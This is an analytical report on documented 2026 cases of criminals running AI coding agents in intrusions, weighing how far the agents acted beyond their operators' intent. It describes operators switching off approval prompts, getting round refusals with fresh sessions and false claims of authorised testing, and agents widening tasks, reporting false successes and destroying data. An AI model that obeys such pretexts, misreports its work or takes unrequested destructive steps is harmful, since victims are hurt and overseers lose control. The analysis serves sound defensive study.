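*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* collects objections from sceptical outside researchers. Some said that, in their experience, agents could not carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. Others pointed out that few of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic had also not named the victims or explained how it detected the attackers and linked them to China. The article includes no reply from Anthropic, whose report had already acknowledged the fabrications and the group's reliance on common open-source tools.

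Later evidence has weakened the objection about capability. The Mexican campaign began the month after Anthropic published, and its logs contain thousands of commands that Claude Code executed, several for each human message. The low success rate is relevant to how dangerous the campaign was, but it has little bearing on autonomy, since an agent can fail without supervision. The complaint about missing detail still holds, because outsiders can examine Anthropic's description of the decision points but cannot recompute the 80 to 90% figure.

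### Approval switched off on purpose

GTG-1002 kept people at the main decision points, but other operators deliberately removed them. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes one such case. In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found 585 files from an intrusion into the ministry in three open folders on a server in Hong Kong. The operator ran the Hermes agent in what its developers call "YOLO mode", which removes the approval prompts for dangerous commands, so almost everything runs unchecked. PCrisk notes from the documentation that a short built-in list of catastrophic actions, such as wiping a file system, stays blocked.

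Hunt.io calls the attack "largely driven" by Hermes. The setting is well documented, but the only evidence of what the agent did with its freedom is five files of output. Two contain results from LinPEAS, a standard script that looks for ways to gain higher privileges on a computer. The other three contain the results of a search for programs with special permissions, a listing of containers and files, and the results of a search of a web folder belonging to the office of the ministry's permanent secretary. That folder contained personnel records going back to 2012.

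All five record exploration. LinPEAS works through a fixed list of checks, so most of its long output reflects decisions by the script's developers. The logs also indicate that the operator told the agent to go through the web folder. The attack code, the hidden access tools and a custom implant were in the same open folders, but Hunt.io acknowledges that an operator could have run those by hand. How the intruder first got in is unknown, and Hunt.io found no evidence that the personnel files left the network. The case establishes that someone used an agent inside a government network with the prompts turned off, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent ran the intrusion.

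The operator CloudSEK investigated that same month left a fuller record of what he wanted. Besides the disabled approval prompts, Panwar, who wrote CloudSEK's report, found automatic approval for any sub-agents the agents started and settings that let many tasks run at once. The operator had trouble turning off the prompts. In messages recovered from the transcripts, he told an agent to change its own program to allow every action by default, and to "stop making me approve everything". He complained that a confirmation pop-up still appeared in Telegram, the chat service he used to run the fleet. Later he ordered an agent to restart itself because the prompts had not gone away.

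These complaints are better evidence than a configuration file, because an approval setting can be a default that nobody thought about or something copied from a tutorial. This man knew what the prompts were for, found them a nuisance and used the agent itself to get rid of them. The messages also show that some prompts still appeared for part of the period, so not every action in the transcripts ran without his consent.

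The division of labour is clearest in his attacks on cryptocurrency companies. He opened each job with the same long template, changing only the target's web address, and left the agents to decide how to investigate the target. A more aggressive version of the template included an instruction never to wait for a person. On the busiest days, July 10 to 13, the agents ran dozens of these sweeps a day, far more than one man could have followed closely.

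His biggest numbers came from other activities. The files list 12,048 hidden administrator accounts on 8,996 WordPress sites, which Panwar attributes to an automated pipeline. The evidence that he installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines comes mainly from his shell history, the record of commands entered at a terminal, so he may well have done that work himself. Panwar's summary, in which the agents ran "the full intrusion lifecycle unattended", combines these activities.

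The agents' names can also mislead. The fleet included Claude Code and Codex, but the operator sent all of their traffic through his own relay to GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied only the frameworks, so this case is not evidence of how Claude behaves without supervision.

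## What the operator wanted, and the ways an agent departs from it

Even when an agent clearly took a step by itself, its operator may or may not have wanted it. Investigators can rarely question these operators, so they infer intent from four kinds of evidence: the instruction, the standing configuration, the aim implied by how the crime makes money, and the operator's reaction afterwards.

### Four kinds of evidence

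The instruction is what the operator typed for the task at hand. Instructions can vary a lot in detail within one operation. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports that hackers used Cursor, a coding agent, to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. They worked with Aurora, a ransomware group, which encrypts victims' files and demands money to restore them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, some of their instructions gave only an objective, such as "tell me what rights the user has". Others named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an earlier attack plan. An agent can pick its own tool and still follow an instruction that gives only an objective, but it departs from the instruction if the operator named a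 different tool.

The standing configuration, meaning the memory files, permission lists and playbooks that apply from one session to the next, can make a vague instruction precise. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal with the handle bandcampro, who used Google's coding agent Gemini CLI between March 19 and April 21, 2026. He ran a small botnet, a set of hijacked computers that take commands from one server, which included eight machines in a dental clinic. When security software began to block their connections, he typed "Study the C2 migration", referring to a guide that laid out the move to a new command server in six steps. The agent then set up the server. Because most of the plan was already in the guide, the agent had less discretion than the wording of the order suggests.

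An operator can also configure an agent in ways that accept a wider range of actions. The French-speaking operator in the Cisco Talos material, who collected data from 54 targets, told his agent to "exhaust ALL possibilities per service" and approved 121 types of command in advance. An agent that tries every way into an account under those instructions isn't overreaching. Target lists can also reveal limits that nobody wrote down. CloudSEK (2026) examined three months of an Aurora operator's target lists, scans and success logs and found no address or domain from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. An attack by his agent on a company in Kazakhstan would very probably have been overreach, even without an order against it.

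How a crime makes money also limits what the criminal can want. An extortionist needs a victim who can read the demand and hopes to get the files back. Aurora's program for one type of server skips the system files, so the machine still starts and can display the ransom note. CloudSEK also gained access to the record of one of the operator's negotiations, which ended in a settlement, and traced the payment. This operator would have lost money if an agent had wrecked victims' machines beyond repair.

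But we can only infer an operator's aim, and the agent's configuration may contradict what we infer. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who ran three agent frameworks against hundreds of online shops, almost unattended. He launched 105 attack projects between September 10 and 15 alone. He planted card-stealing scripts on five companies' websites. Such scripts earn nothing once a shop goes offline, which suggests he wanted the shops to keep running. Yet in at least one breach, the agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data. The agent was following the operator's own playbook, which contained cleanup instructions that could delete data. He may have written them carelessly, or he may not have cared what happened to a shop after he had robbed it.

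The operator's reaction is often the best evidence of what he would not accept. bandcampro also ran a Telegram channel in which he posed as an American patriot to about 17,000 subscribers, whom he planned to defraud. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* recounts that he and Gemini built software to write and publish posts in this character, and that he then apparently slept for nine hours. When he returned, he complained that "it was posting all night, every 20 minutes without a break", and that Russian slang had slipped into the English text. Gemini changed the schedule to look like a person's day.

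His complaint fits his aim, since a supposed patriot who posts all night and uses Russian slang won't fool people for long. But it doesn't show that he had forbidden night posts beforehand, and he had probably never thought about them. The software could send posts to him for approval, but it also had a switch for publishing without review. An operator's reaction can therefore reveal a preference he formed only when he saw the result. Silence is even weaker evidence, because the operator may not have read the log.

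### Why broad orders hide overreach

Anthropic describes data thieves who give an agent a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or retrieving data from a long list of targets. The agent examines the system, writes and runs scripts, and repeats the process until the task is complete. Very often, the operator doesn't understand the system he is robbing. This makes overreach hard to identify, because an operator who doesn't know that a backup server exists has no particular wish about it. An investigator can only ask what the operator would have accepted, and must usually infer the answer from his goal and his reactions.

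A Spanish-speaking operator in the Cisco Talos material shows how great this uncertainty can be. He gave his agent the identity of "Alex", a criminal hacker, along with written material on extracting credentials and draining cryptocurrency wallets. Once they had established a method, he let the agent work through a list of apps on its own and report their flaws. In at least one case it went "well past demonstration", in the researchers' words. It copied a database of more than 1,300 users, exploited a game's economy to reach the top of the leaderboard and prepared a withdrawal of funds. This would be gross overreach by a hired tester, who is supposed to prove a flaw and stop, but it was arguably what an agent configured as a thief was meant to do.

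The agent also wrote in its diary that it gave a victim's chat bot a name that advertised the attack. This is harder to reconcile with quiet theft, because such a name alerts the victim. But the diary is the agent's own account, and the researchers report no reaction from the operator, so even this is only suspected overreach.

Explicit prohibitions make overreach much easier to judge. A Chinese-speaking operator who wanted free access to live camera streams told his agent to avoid brute-force guessing and deceiving people, and to stay behind a proxy, a server that hides where traffic comes from. Breaking any of these rules would have been overreach, whatever else he wanted. The agent took more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions, and Cisco Talos describes no breach of the rules in the streaming work. The agent found recordings it could fetch directly from the media server.

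Few of the recovered orders contain limits this clear. Criminals' logs show few proven overreaches, perhaps partly because the agents were obedient, but also because their operators prohibited very little.

### Telling the departures apart

An agent can depart from its operator's intent in six ways. The table starts with delegated discretion, which is easily mistaken for a departure.

| What the agent did | Test |
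|---|---|
| Used delegated discretion | The operator left the choice open, and the action served the result he ordered |
| Widened the task | The agent pursued a further result that the order did not need and the operator had not left open |
| Used unwanted means | The agent pursued the right result by a method the operator would have rejected if he had seen the plan |
| Botched the task | The operator would have approved the plan, but the agent carried it out badly |
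| Harmed the operator | The operator ended up worse off than if he had never given the order |
| Reported falsely | The agent's account contradicts what the computer returned or what the agent did |
| Refused | The agent declined the task and told the operator so |

Only widening and unwanted means are overreach by definition, and only if the operator would not have accepted them. Harm to the operator is an outcome, so it can accompany any of the others. One incident may need several labels.

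A disputed step is discretion if the agent needed it to fulfill the order, and widening if it did not. In the case of the junior security tester whose agent tried about 1.9 million passwords, one test suggested that a website had a flaw, and the agent went on to probe for internal services behind the site. This was widening if the tester had asked only whether the flaw existed, but discretion if he wanted to know how far it would let him go. Cisco Talos notes that he often named only the outcome he wanted, so either reading is possible.

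The password attack itself followed the tester's instructions, although it looks like a much bigger escalation. The tester told the agent to turn a harmless demonstration into a tool that found real passwords, then to run a well-known password list through it, and then to enlarge the batches. A reader who saw only the agent's commands would see the attack growing and might easily blame the agent for the tester's decisions.

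In a harder case from the same log, the tester acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to his target, and password attacks on that server followed. The order of events alone doesn't show who started them. If he ordered the attacks, he widened the task himself, but if the agent began them after he had ruled the server out, it overreached.

Asking whether the operator would have approved the planned action beforehand helps distinguish unwanted means from botched work. In the Telegram case, he might have stopped a plan to publish all night, which would make the night posts unwanted means. He would have approved a plan to write English posts in an American's voice, so the Russian slang was botched work. Both could also have harmed him by exposing the fraud. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* mentions a related risk from other intrusions,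 in which AI-assisted activity left labels on victims' systems that could reveal the attack.

### Fifty-nine proposals

In the bandcampro logs, the agent proposed 59 improvements without being asked. Trend Micro's summary seems to count proposals over the whole campaign, but its conclusion places all 59 in the session in which the agent moved the command server. That would be about one proposal for every three or four logs if they were spread over 200 logs, or one every few minutes if they all came in the migration session, which lasted two hours and forty minutes including the operator's break.

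Trend Micro describes one proposal that the operator clearly accepted. The agent worked out that traffic was going to both the old server and the new one, and told him to shut down the old one. Ten minutes later he had done so. The agent also suggested that he use an idle machine in the botnet, but the report doesn't record his answer or how many proposals he accepted in total.

A proposal isn't overreach, even if the operator rejects it, because the decision stays with him. However, the figure of 59 covers "suggestions or enhancements", and an enhancement may be something the agent had already done. When the new server returned errors, for instance, the agent changed the setup until requests got through. The operator wanted a working server and had left the repairs to the agent, so those changes were within the discretion he had given it. A useful count would separate the proposals he accepted,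 rejected or ignored from the changes the agent made before he could answer, because only those changes could include overreach. The published figure is good evidence that the agent took a lot of initiative, but it is almost no evidence that the agent disobeyed.

Other figures in the report also call for caution. Trend Micro attributes 11% of the text to the operator and 89% to the model, but says the model wrote twelve times as many words as he did, when 89 is only about eight times 11. The report also says he did none of the debugging, while Trend Micro's earlier account of the same session describes him and Gemini debugging together. The logs support the claim that he set goals and the agent did nearly all the technical work, but not the exact shares.

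They also show some outright failures. In another task, the agent found a possible way into a company's network from a stolen collection of passwords, but the session grew too long and the model lost track of what it was doing. The operator had wanted the intrusion and would have approved the plan, so this was a failure of competence, and it spared the company.

### Mistakes and false reports

Cisco Talos's bulk-mail case contains much more botched work. The operator had lists with tens of millions of email addresses and wanted to know which still worked. His system sent each address a harmless-looking privacy notice and recorded whether it arrived. He left nearly all the engineering to the agent, giving it orders as short as "u do it" or "u need to do it all". The agent inspected the server, chose a design, made the changes and checked the result.

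The checks often failed to catch serious faults. Email providers use a digital signature to verify who sent a message, and the signatures on this operator's mail failed throughout the recorded period, with Google's monitoring page showing a pass rate of 0.0% day after day. Gmail eventually slowed his mail down. The system also queued far more messages than it could deliver, and a memory fault crashed one of its status pages. The operator noticed many of these problems and sent the agent back to investigate its own work, at one point asking it to reconstruct "who changed what and when". The agent spent a substantial share of the five sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

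The agent had the authority to do all of this. The operator wanted a working mail system and had handed over the technical decisions so completely that almost any repair was within the agent's discretion. But the botched work damaged his product, which was the delivery records. The system listed all 2,050 messages as delivered, so he could no longer use its data to tell live addresses from dead ones.

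That delivery report was wrong, but whether the agent reported falsely depends on what produced the number. If the agent botched the counter, it may have passed on the wrong number without knowing. If it had seen the failed deliveries and still announced complete success, it reported falsely. The test is whether the agent's statement contradicts results it had already received. This doesn't require intent to deceive, which logs are rarely enough to establish.

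The botnet migration contains a milder example, in which the agent claimed success too early and corrected itself after checking. The operator gave his order at 12:42. At 12:48, according to Trend Micro, Gemini declared "VICTORY!", hence the "six minutes" in the later article's title. The new server was running, but when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, the agent reported that none of the hijacked machines had connected to it. He did not regain control of all of them until 15:22.

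In Aurora's Cursor sessions, most commands failed at first, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, and some tasks never succeeded. In those cases, the attacker received only a report of what the agent had tried. The agent did the work badly but told him so. An operator can correct a failure he knows about, but invented results, such as those Claude gave the GTG-1002 group, lead him to act on a success that never happened. False reports therefore weaken control more than their immediate damage suggests, because the operator relies on the agent's reports to decide whether to intervene.

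### Refusals

An agent that refuses a criminal operator's request departs from what the operator wants, but it does what society, its developer and the intended victims would want. Agents in the recovered logs refused often enough to annoy their operators, but their refusals were seldom firm enough to stop them.

Sometimes the refusal comes too late. The man who built a tool for flooding websites with traffic first told the model that he was testing his home network's defences. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the tool. It began to object when he asked for changes and large numbers of Android televisions started to connect. He insisted that the devices were his own virtual machines, but the model kept objecting. As Cisco Talos points out, it had already delivered the basic tool by then, so its objections could only delay his repairs.

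In other cases the agent refuses in time, but the refusal doesn't last. Help Net Security describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organizations in late June 2026. During one intrusion, Claude identified the target as a live production system with no confirmed permission from its owner, and refused to continue. The operator then opened a new session, which didn't carry over that conclusion. He claimed that he was allowed to test the target and repeated his request, and Claude complied even though nothing about the target had changed.

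The Aurora hackers did much the same with Cursor. They restarted conversations after refusals and repeated that the work was a security test, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. In one log, the agent concluded that the work was legal because the target was only a test system. The agent still applied a rule about permission, but it relied on what the hackers told it, and they had the strongest reason to lie.

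Some refusals held. When bandcampro asked Gemini for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, the model declined to write it, even for use on test machines. Where he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to other tasks. But on several other occasions, Gemini declined to do something itself and then suggested how he could do it by hand. Anyone reading the logs therefore has to check what followed a refusal before concluding that the operator got no help.

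These cases probably make refusals look weaker than they are. Researchers find most of the cases by studying successful break-ins, so they usually miss criminals who give up after a refusal. The logs are good evidence that a persistent operator can often get past a refusal, but they can't show how many people refusals stopped.

Disobeying an operator and being dangerous are different things. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models objected in the Hephaestus operation, which broke into a series of organizations in Southeast Asia. The operation's agents apparently did as they were told, which made them dangerous. The agent that stopped at the live production system disobeyed, and its refusal protected the victim while it lasted. The same operator's agent was carrying out a task for him when it left an Australian utility's firewall unreachable. If we counted every act against an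 operator's wishes as a warning sign, the refusing agent would rank as the worst of the three.

An open refusal also leaves the operator in control in the strict sense, since each of these operators could still end the session, start another or switch to a different model. An agent that pretended to cooperate while sabotaging the attack might protect the victim better, but its reports would be false. A lawful operator would then have reason to doubt the same model's reports whenever the model disapproved of a task.

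## Agents that chose targets or exposed their operator

In two cases from the first half of 2026, an agent went after a target that its operator had apparently not named. In January, Claude singled out an industrial control system at a Mexican water utility. In May, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on targeting one software product and switched to another. That operator's agent also put the operator's private files on the open internet. Whether either agent overreached depends on what the operators ordered, and investigators recovered only some of the orders. Much of the coverage nevertheless presents both cases as agents acting on their own.

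### The gateway at the water utility

The utility, Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, handles water and drainage for the Monterrey area. The intruder was the same attacker who used Claude Code to break into a series of Mexican government organizations. Gambit Security, which had recovered the attacker's files, asked Dragos, which specializes in securing industrial systems, to examine this part of the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them attack scripts that AI models wrote. The files also included logs of exchanges with the models, according to *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems*, an article by the outlet Cyber Security News.

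The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather intelligence across it. While cataloguing the machines, Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between the office network and the industrial equipment. Anyone who logs in to a web page on that server can monitor and control parts of the industrial system. Claude recognized what the gateway was, rated it a strategically significant target and noted that a single password protected the page. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords. Two rounds of automated login attempts failed. The attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the control systems.

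Claude was using discretion the attacker had delegated to it when it found the water utility's control gateway and ranked it highly. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker did not specifically ask it to look for industrial equipment, and Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* stresses "what the AI did without being asked". But an order to map a network covers everything on it, and the map would have been less useful with the gateway unlabelled. An intruder who asks for intelligence also wants to know which machines matter. According to Cyber Security News, the attacker also presented the work as an authorized security test, and a client would expect a hired tester to report an exposed control gateway.

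The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied it within hours of the break-in. Dragos argues that far more criminals know how to attack office networks than industrial ones, so a model that recognizes industrial equipment may lead many of them to targets they would have overlooked. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and profits from such warnings, but its account of the gateway is easier to believe because it also plays down parts of the case. It found that the models contributed no new way of attacking industrial systems, and it has not seen criminals use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

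### Who ordered the password attempts

Guessing passwords goes beyond mapping, so how to judge this step depends on who decided to take it. Dragos reports that Claude made the attempts but doesn't say whether the attacker ordered them. It claims that Claude acted unprompted in identifying the industrial environment, judging its value and starting to develop a way in, but it doesn't extend that claim to the password attempts.

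Other accounts differ on Claude's role in the attempts. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) says Claude launched them. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's security body, says Claude both recommended and executed them. SecurityWeek says Claude recommended the attempts and "directed two rounds" of them. Cyber Security News says Claude advised the attackers to make them, but doesn't say who started them. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) says only that an AI pointed out the gateway and suggested a way in.

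In four of these five accounts, Claude proposed or suggested the method, which is probably the best clue that somebody was there to accept it. Cyber Security News also reproduces an image of Claude's response, which identifies the gateway's web page as the most promising next step. Elsewhere in the campaign, the attacker sent prompts often, averaging 32 in each session on a victim's systems. Gambit's report, in a passage that Thomson Reuters quotes, calls the wider breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation".

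The attacker most likely saw the proposal and either approved it or told Claude to carry on. Neither would make this overreach, because Claude was following an instruction if he approved the proposal, and using discretion he had delegated if he typed something like "continue".

Claude may instead have gone from mapping the network to guessing passwords without any message in between. That would have widened the task, because mapping a network doesn't require getting into the gateway. But it would be overreach only if the attacker would not have accepted it. Someone who was already stealing passwords and government records might well have welcomed another way in, and none of these accounts records an objection. However, the attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems, and an attack on a city's water supply could bring a much more determined police response than data theft. Without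 the messages between Claude's proposal and the first attempt, we can at most suspect overreach.

### One instruction and a change of target

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the second case on July 30, 2026. The operator, a Chinese speaker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan, ran a DeepSeek model in the Hermes framework and sent it orders through Telegram. The researchers reconstructed one session, from May 7, 2026. They recovered the initial task but no later input from the operator, and the text of their report doesn't quote the task.

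The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building automated workflows. Using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, it found 84 installations. It downloaded published attack code and identified one installation with the flaw that the code targeted. The attack failed because it required settings the target didn't have. The agent noted that there were few installations and probably none it could exploit, and wrote, "Search for larger-scale vulns" (vulnerabilities).

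It then counted the installations of ten product families and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for popular attack code from 2026. It compared the candidates by severity of flaw, number of installations and ease of attack. It chose n8n, another workflow tool, for which it had found attack code that "looks extremely promising!" After working out which versions were vulnerable, it began checking installations in China.

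Three of them ran vulnerable versions. One had web forms of roughly the kind the attack needed, but the forms required a login. The agent read the attack code again, recognized the problem and scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations for a form that didn't require one. It found none, and the recovered log ends there.

| Stage of the n8n search | Number |
|---|---|
| Installations that FOFA listed worldwide | 647,017 |
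| Installations that FOFA listed in China | 25,209 |
| Addresses in the agent's sample | about 100 |
| Addresses where the agent checked the version | about 40 |
| Vulnerable versions found | 3 |
| Installations compromised | 0 |

The scan of more than 50 other installations probably covered the rest of the sample. If so, the agent contacted about 100 addresses at most.

### Whether the switch was overreach

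The operator seems to have left the agent free to change targets. The log contains a reason for the switch, unlike cases in government tests where agents were confused about their targets. The switch also fits what Unit 42 found about the operator, who maintained a program that collected newly disclosed flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sent alerts to Telegram. The operator had also given the agent a written procedure for searching FOFA. An operator who automates the search for new flaws in many products is unlikely to object when an agent switches from one product to another.

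The missing wording of the operator's instructions could still change this verdict. If the task was to find something exploitable, switching away from Langflow was part of it. If the operator named only Langflow, the agent widened the task, though the operator's habits suggest that they would have accepted the result. The case for overreach would be strong only if the operator had ordered the agent to stay with Langflow, and nothing in the report suggests such an order.

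It is harder to tell whether the agent chose the country. Unit 42 places the operator in China, and the agent's targets in this session were also Chinese. The Aurora ransomware operator whose target lists CloudSEK examined seems to have avoided a group of countries, and a hacker in China might have similar reasons to avoid Chinese systems. Unit 42 observes that the operator apparently let DeepSeek narrow the range of targets, but doesn't establish who limited the search to China. If the initial task set that limit, the agent was following its instructions, but if the agent set it, it may have exposed the operator to more legal risk than they wanted.

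It is also uncertain how closely the operator was watching. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away", but Unit 42 established only that it could not recover any further input. The operator may have been reading the agent's progress on Telegram and seen no reason to interrupt.

The approval settings don't settle this either. Unit 42 says the operator removed permission checks from all four AI tools on the server, but the "yolo" setting it lists belonged to Qwen Code, which the operator barely used. Unit 42 lists no approval setting for Hermes, only the lack of a built-in safety layer and some custom attack procedures, including one for getting past a model's refusals. Hermes does have approval prompts for dangerous commands, which the intruder at Thailand's finance ministry had switched off. The DeepSeek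 agent probably ran unattended too, but the main evidence is the uninterrupted log.

The agent looked at dozens of installations and found none that met the conditions its attacks needed. Unit 42 considers this a narrow failure, because ordinary settings on the targets were all that stopped the attacks. That is true of the individual machines, but attack code that works only on an unusual configuration will fail most of the time, whoever runs it. The agent also surveyed ten product families and checked versions on about 40 addresses, which a competent person with a few scripts could probably do in a day or two. This is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of manual targeting analysis in minutes.

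The log shows that the agent could recover from a failed plan without help. It recognized that its first target was a dead end, found another, worked out why the second attack was failing and changed its search accordingly. But adapting this way doesn't mean that the agent succeeded or that it disobeyed its operator.

### The victims came from manual work

The same operator did break into other systems. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator had taken data from three organizations by exploiting a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic and remote access, and had run commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. Unit 42 classes both campaigns as manual because the operator used conventional scripts and attacked the targets directly. The operator returned to one target, a government body in Malaysia, over several days, refining the attack and later hiding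 where the connection came from. The agent was far less persistent with any of its own targets.

The researchers counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous work. The true total may be higher because the operator had deleted a file listing the hosts for one batch of attacks.

The operator may have used AI even in the work described as "manual". They had given Codex full access to the folders where they developed attack code, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful campaigns. Codex might have helped write the tools, but the researchers could not check because the operator had turned off local storage of its responses. OpenAI told them that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The record for Claude Code is clearer because its ten entries contain only connection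 tests, model checks and a request to install software.

Even if Codex wrote some of the code, the evidence still shows that a person chose and attacked the organizations that lost data. In the DeepSeek session, the agent chose a target independently, but there were no victims.

### The open home directory

Researchers know about the case because the Hermes agent, in response to a Telegram command, started a file server that shared the operator's entire home directory. Anyone who found the server could read the operator's access keys, attack scripts, target lists, command history and session logs. Sharing a separate folder with only the necessary files would have been safer.

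The operator did not want to be exposed. They had emptied attack folders after use and stopped Codex from storing conversations, which suggests they were trying to leave little evidence. Their intent about Langflow and n8n is much less clear.

Accounts disagree about whether the agent or its operator made the mistake. Unit 42 calls the exposure inadvertent and says the agent's autonomy directly caused it, and UT Austin RSOC also describes it as the agent's error. Paganini (2026), in *AI Runs the Hack*, blames "one careless mistake" by the attacker. The answer depends on the Telegram command, which Unit 42 does not quote. If the operator told the agent to share the home directory, the mistake was the operator's. But the agent chose badly if the operator asked for a file server, or for something that required one, and left the choice of folder open. Unit 42's description favours the second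 reading.

On that reading, the exposure was a botched task that also harmed the operator. The operator would presumably have approved a plan to share some files through a temporary server. Simple file servers of this kind share whatever folder they start in, so the agent probably made an error in carrying out that plan by starting the server without first moving to a safer folder. Sharing the whole home directory could also be called an unwanted means, because the operator would have rejected it had they foreseen it, but it served no purpose in the task. Confining the agent to a separate folder would have prevented the damage in either case.

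The exposure arguably fits the broad sense of loss of control, because the agent acted against the operator's clear wish for secrecy and nobody stopped it before outsiders had seen the files. It falls far short of the strict sense, because nothing suggests that the operator would have had trouble shutting down the server after noticing the exposure. The agent did not resist or conceal anything and had no evident aim of its own, but a careless agent with too much access can still seriously harm its operator.

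Unit 42 adds that manual work would not have produced the forensic evidence. That is true of the agent's session logs, but a hacker who works by hand also accumulates scripts, keys, target lists and a command history. People also left folders open to the internet long before they used agents.

### How the case grew in retelling

FOFA listed 647,017 n8n installations, and the agent used that count to judge whether the product was worth attacking. But a later paper described exploitation against more than 647,000 systems. That is about 16,000 times the number of addresses whose version the agent checked, and the agent did not successfully exploit any of them.

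Smaller changes have also made the agent look more successful. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes an autonomous campaign against 460 targets and credits the agent with obtaining login cookies from three compromised systems. Unit 42 attributes the 460 targets to both autonomous and manual work, and the three data thefts to manual work alone. It reports that the operator searched the stolen data for login cookies, but does not report that the agent obtained any. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public database of AI incidents, also attributes data theft to the AI-driven attacks. Someone counting incidents from the database could easily record a successful autonomous theft that never took place.

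Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* wrongly describes Hermes, the agent framework, as one of DeepSeek's models. The error is small, but it hides that the operator chose the model and the framework separately. The home directory was exposed because of what the framework let the agent reach on the machine, so replacing DeepSeek with a model that refused more attacks might not have prevented the exposure.

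Unit 42's own wording encouraged some of this exaggeration. Unit 42 opens its summary with an "autonomous hacking campaign" and in its conclusion credits AI with dramatically increasing the speed and scale of the operator's campaigns. The report mentions only below the summary that the autonomous part compromised nothing. The summary does say that manual exploitation achieved the confirmed impact, but a reader who stops there may not realize that the agent therefore had no confirmed victims.

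Later accounts can also make an agent look less independent than it was. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) moves the Monterrey intrusion to late 2024 and says the attacker asked Claude to explain industrial protocols and suggest ways into the control network. It also says Claude supplied no attack tools, although Dragos found that Claude had written a 17,000-line program for the intrusion. In this version the attacker was looking for industrial systems from the start, which contradicts the finding that made the case important.

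## A ransomware agent that left nothing to ransom

The JadePuffer attack of June 2026 did lasting damage, unlike the password guessing at Monterrey or the DeepSeek agent's search for a target. An AI agent encrypted a victim's configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note. It apparently kept no key to undo the encryption, which left the operator nothing to sell back. The agent may have ruined its operator's crime, but the same traces would fit an operator who planned badly or never meant to return the data, and nobody has published the operator's orders.

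### From one server to another

Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, describes the attack in *JADEPUFFER*. The agent got in through a server running Langflow, the workflow tool that the DeepSeek agent had also tried to attack. It used a published flaw that lets strangers run code. It collected passwords and access keys, copied Langflow's own database, opened a file store that still had its default password, and set up a task that contacted the attacker's machine every half hour.

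The agent then used the Langflow server to reach its main target, a separate database server. It logged in as the administrator with a password it had not found on the Langflow server. Clark does not know where the password came from.

The second server also ran Nacos, a program that stores the settings other programs need to work together. The agent created an administrator account for itself in Nacos and spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the underlying machine. It then made an encrypted copy of 1,342 configuration records, deleted the original table and the table of earlier versions, and added a new table containing the ransom note. Two minutes later it added a revised note with the exact number of records. It also deleted whole databases, which it chose by value and size, according to comments in its code.

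### Which machine was a decoy

Sysdig watched all this from the Langflow server, which was almost certainly a decoy. Clark never calls it one, but he mentions text planted for an attacker to read and says a stolen password file ended up "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it. The operator also got back into the server through the same flaw after Sysdig had published its findings. A real victim would presumably have read the report and fixed the flaw. So the passwords in the file store were probably bait, and the thefts in the first half of the attack probably harmed nobody.

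The database server seems to have been real. Clark calls it a production server and withholds its address. Some of its databases had names that referred to customers, users and invitations, which suggests that it belonged to an ordinary business. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, he says that a person chose the victim and that Sysdig had not seen operations against other victims.

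But the evidence for this victim comes from one company, Sysdig. *JADEPUFFER*, an entry in the security company WatchGuard's ransomware tracker, acknowledges that Sysdig is the source of most of what is known. Clark doesn't name the owner or describe any contact with one. He infers the damage from code that passed through the Langflow server and from the responses to that code. Someone else's decoy could have produced the same traffic, though the database names make that unlikely. It is reasonable to conclude that there was one real victim, but this hasn't been confirmed.

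Sysdig's evidence about control is also limited. It has the code the agent sent and at least some of what came back. Clark acknowledges that he could not see the agent's system prompt or configuration, and he reports no messages from the operator.

### What the agent did by itself

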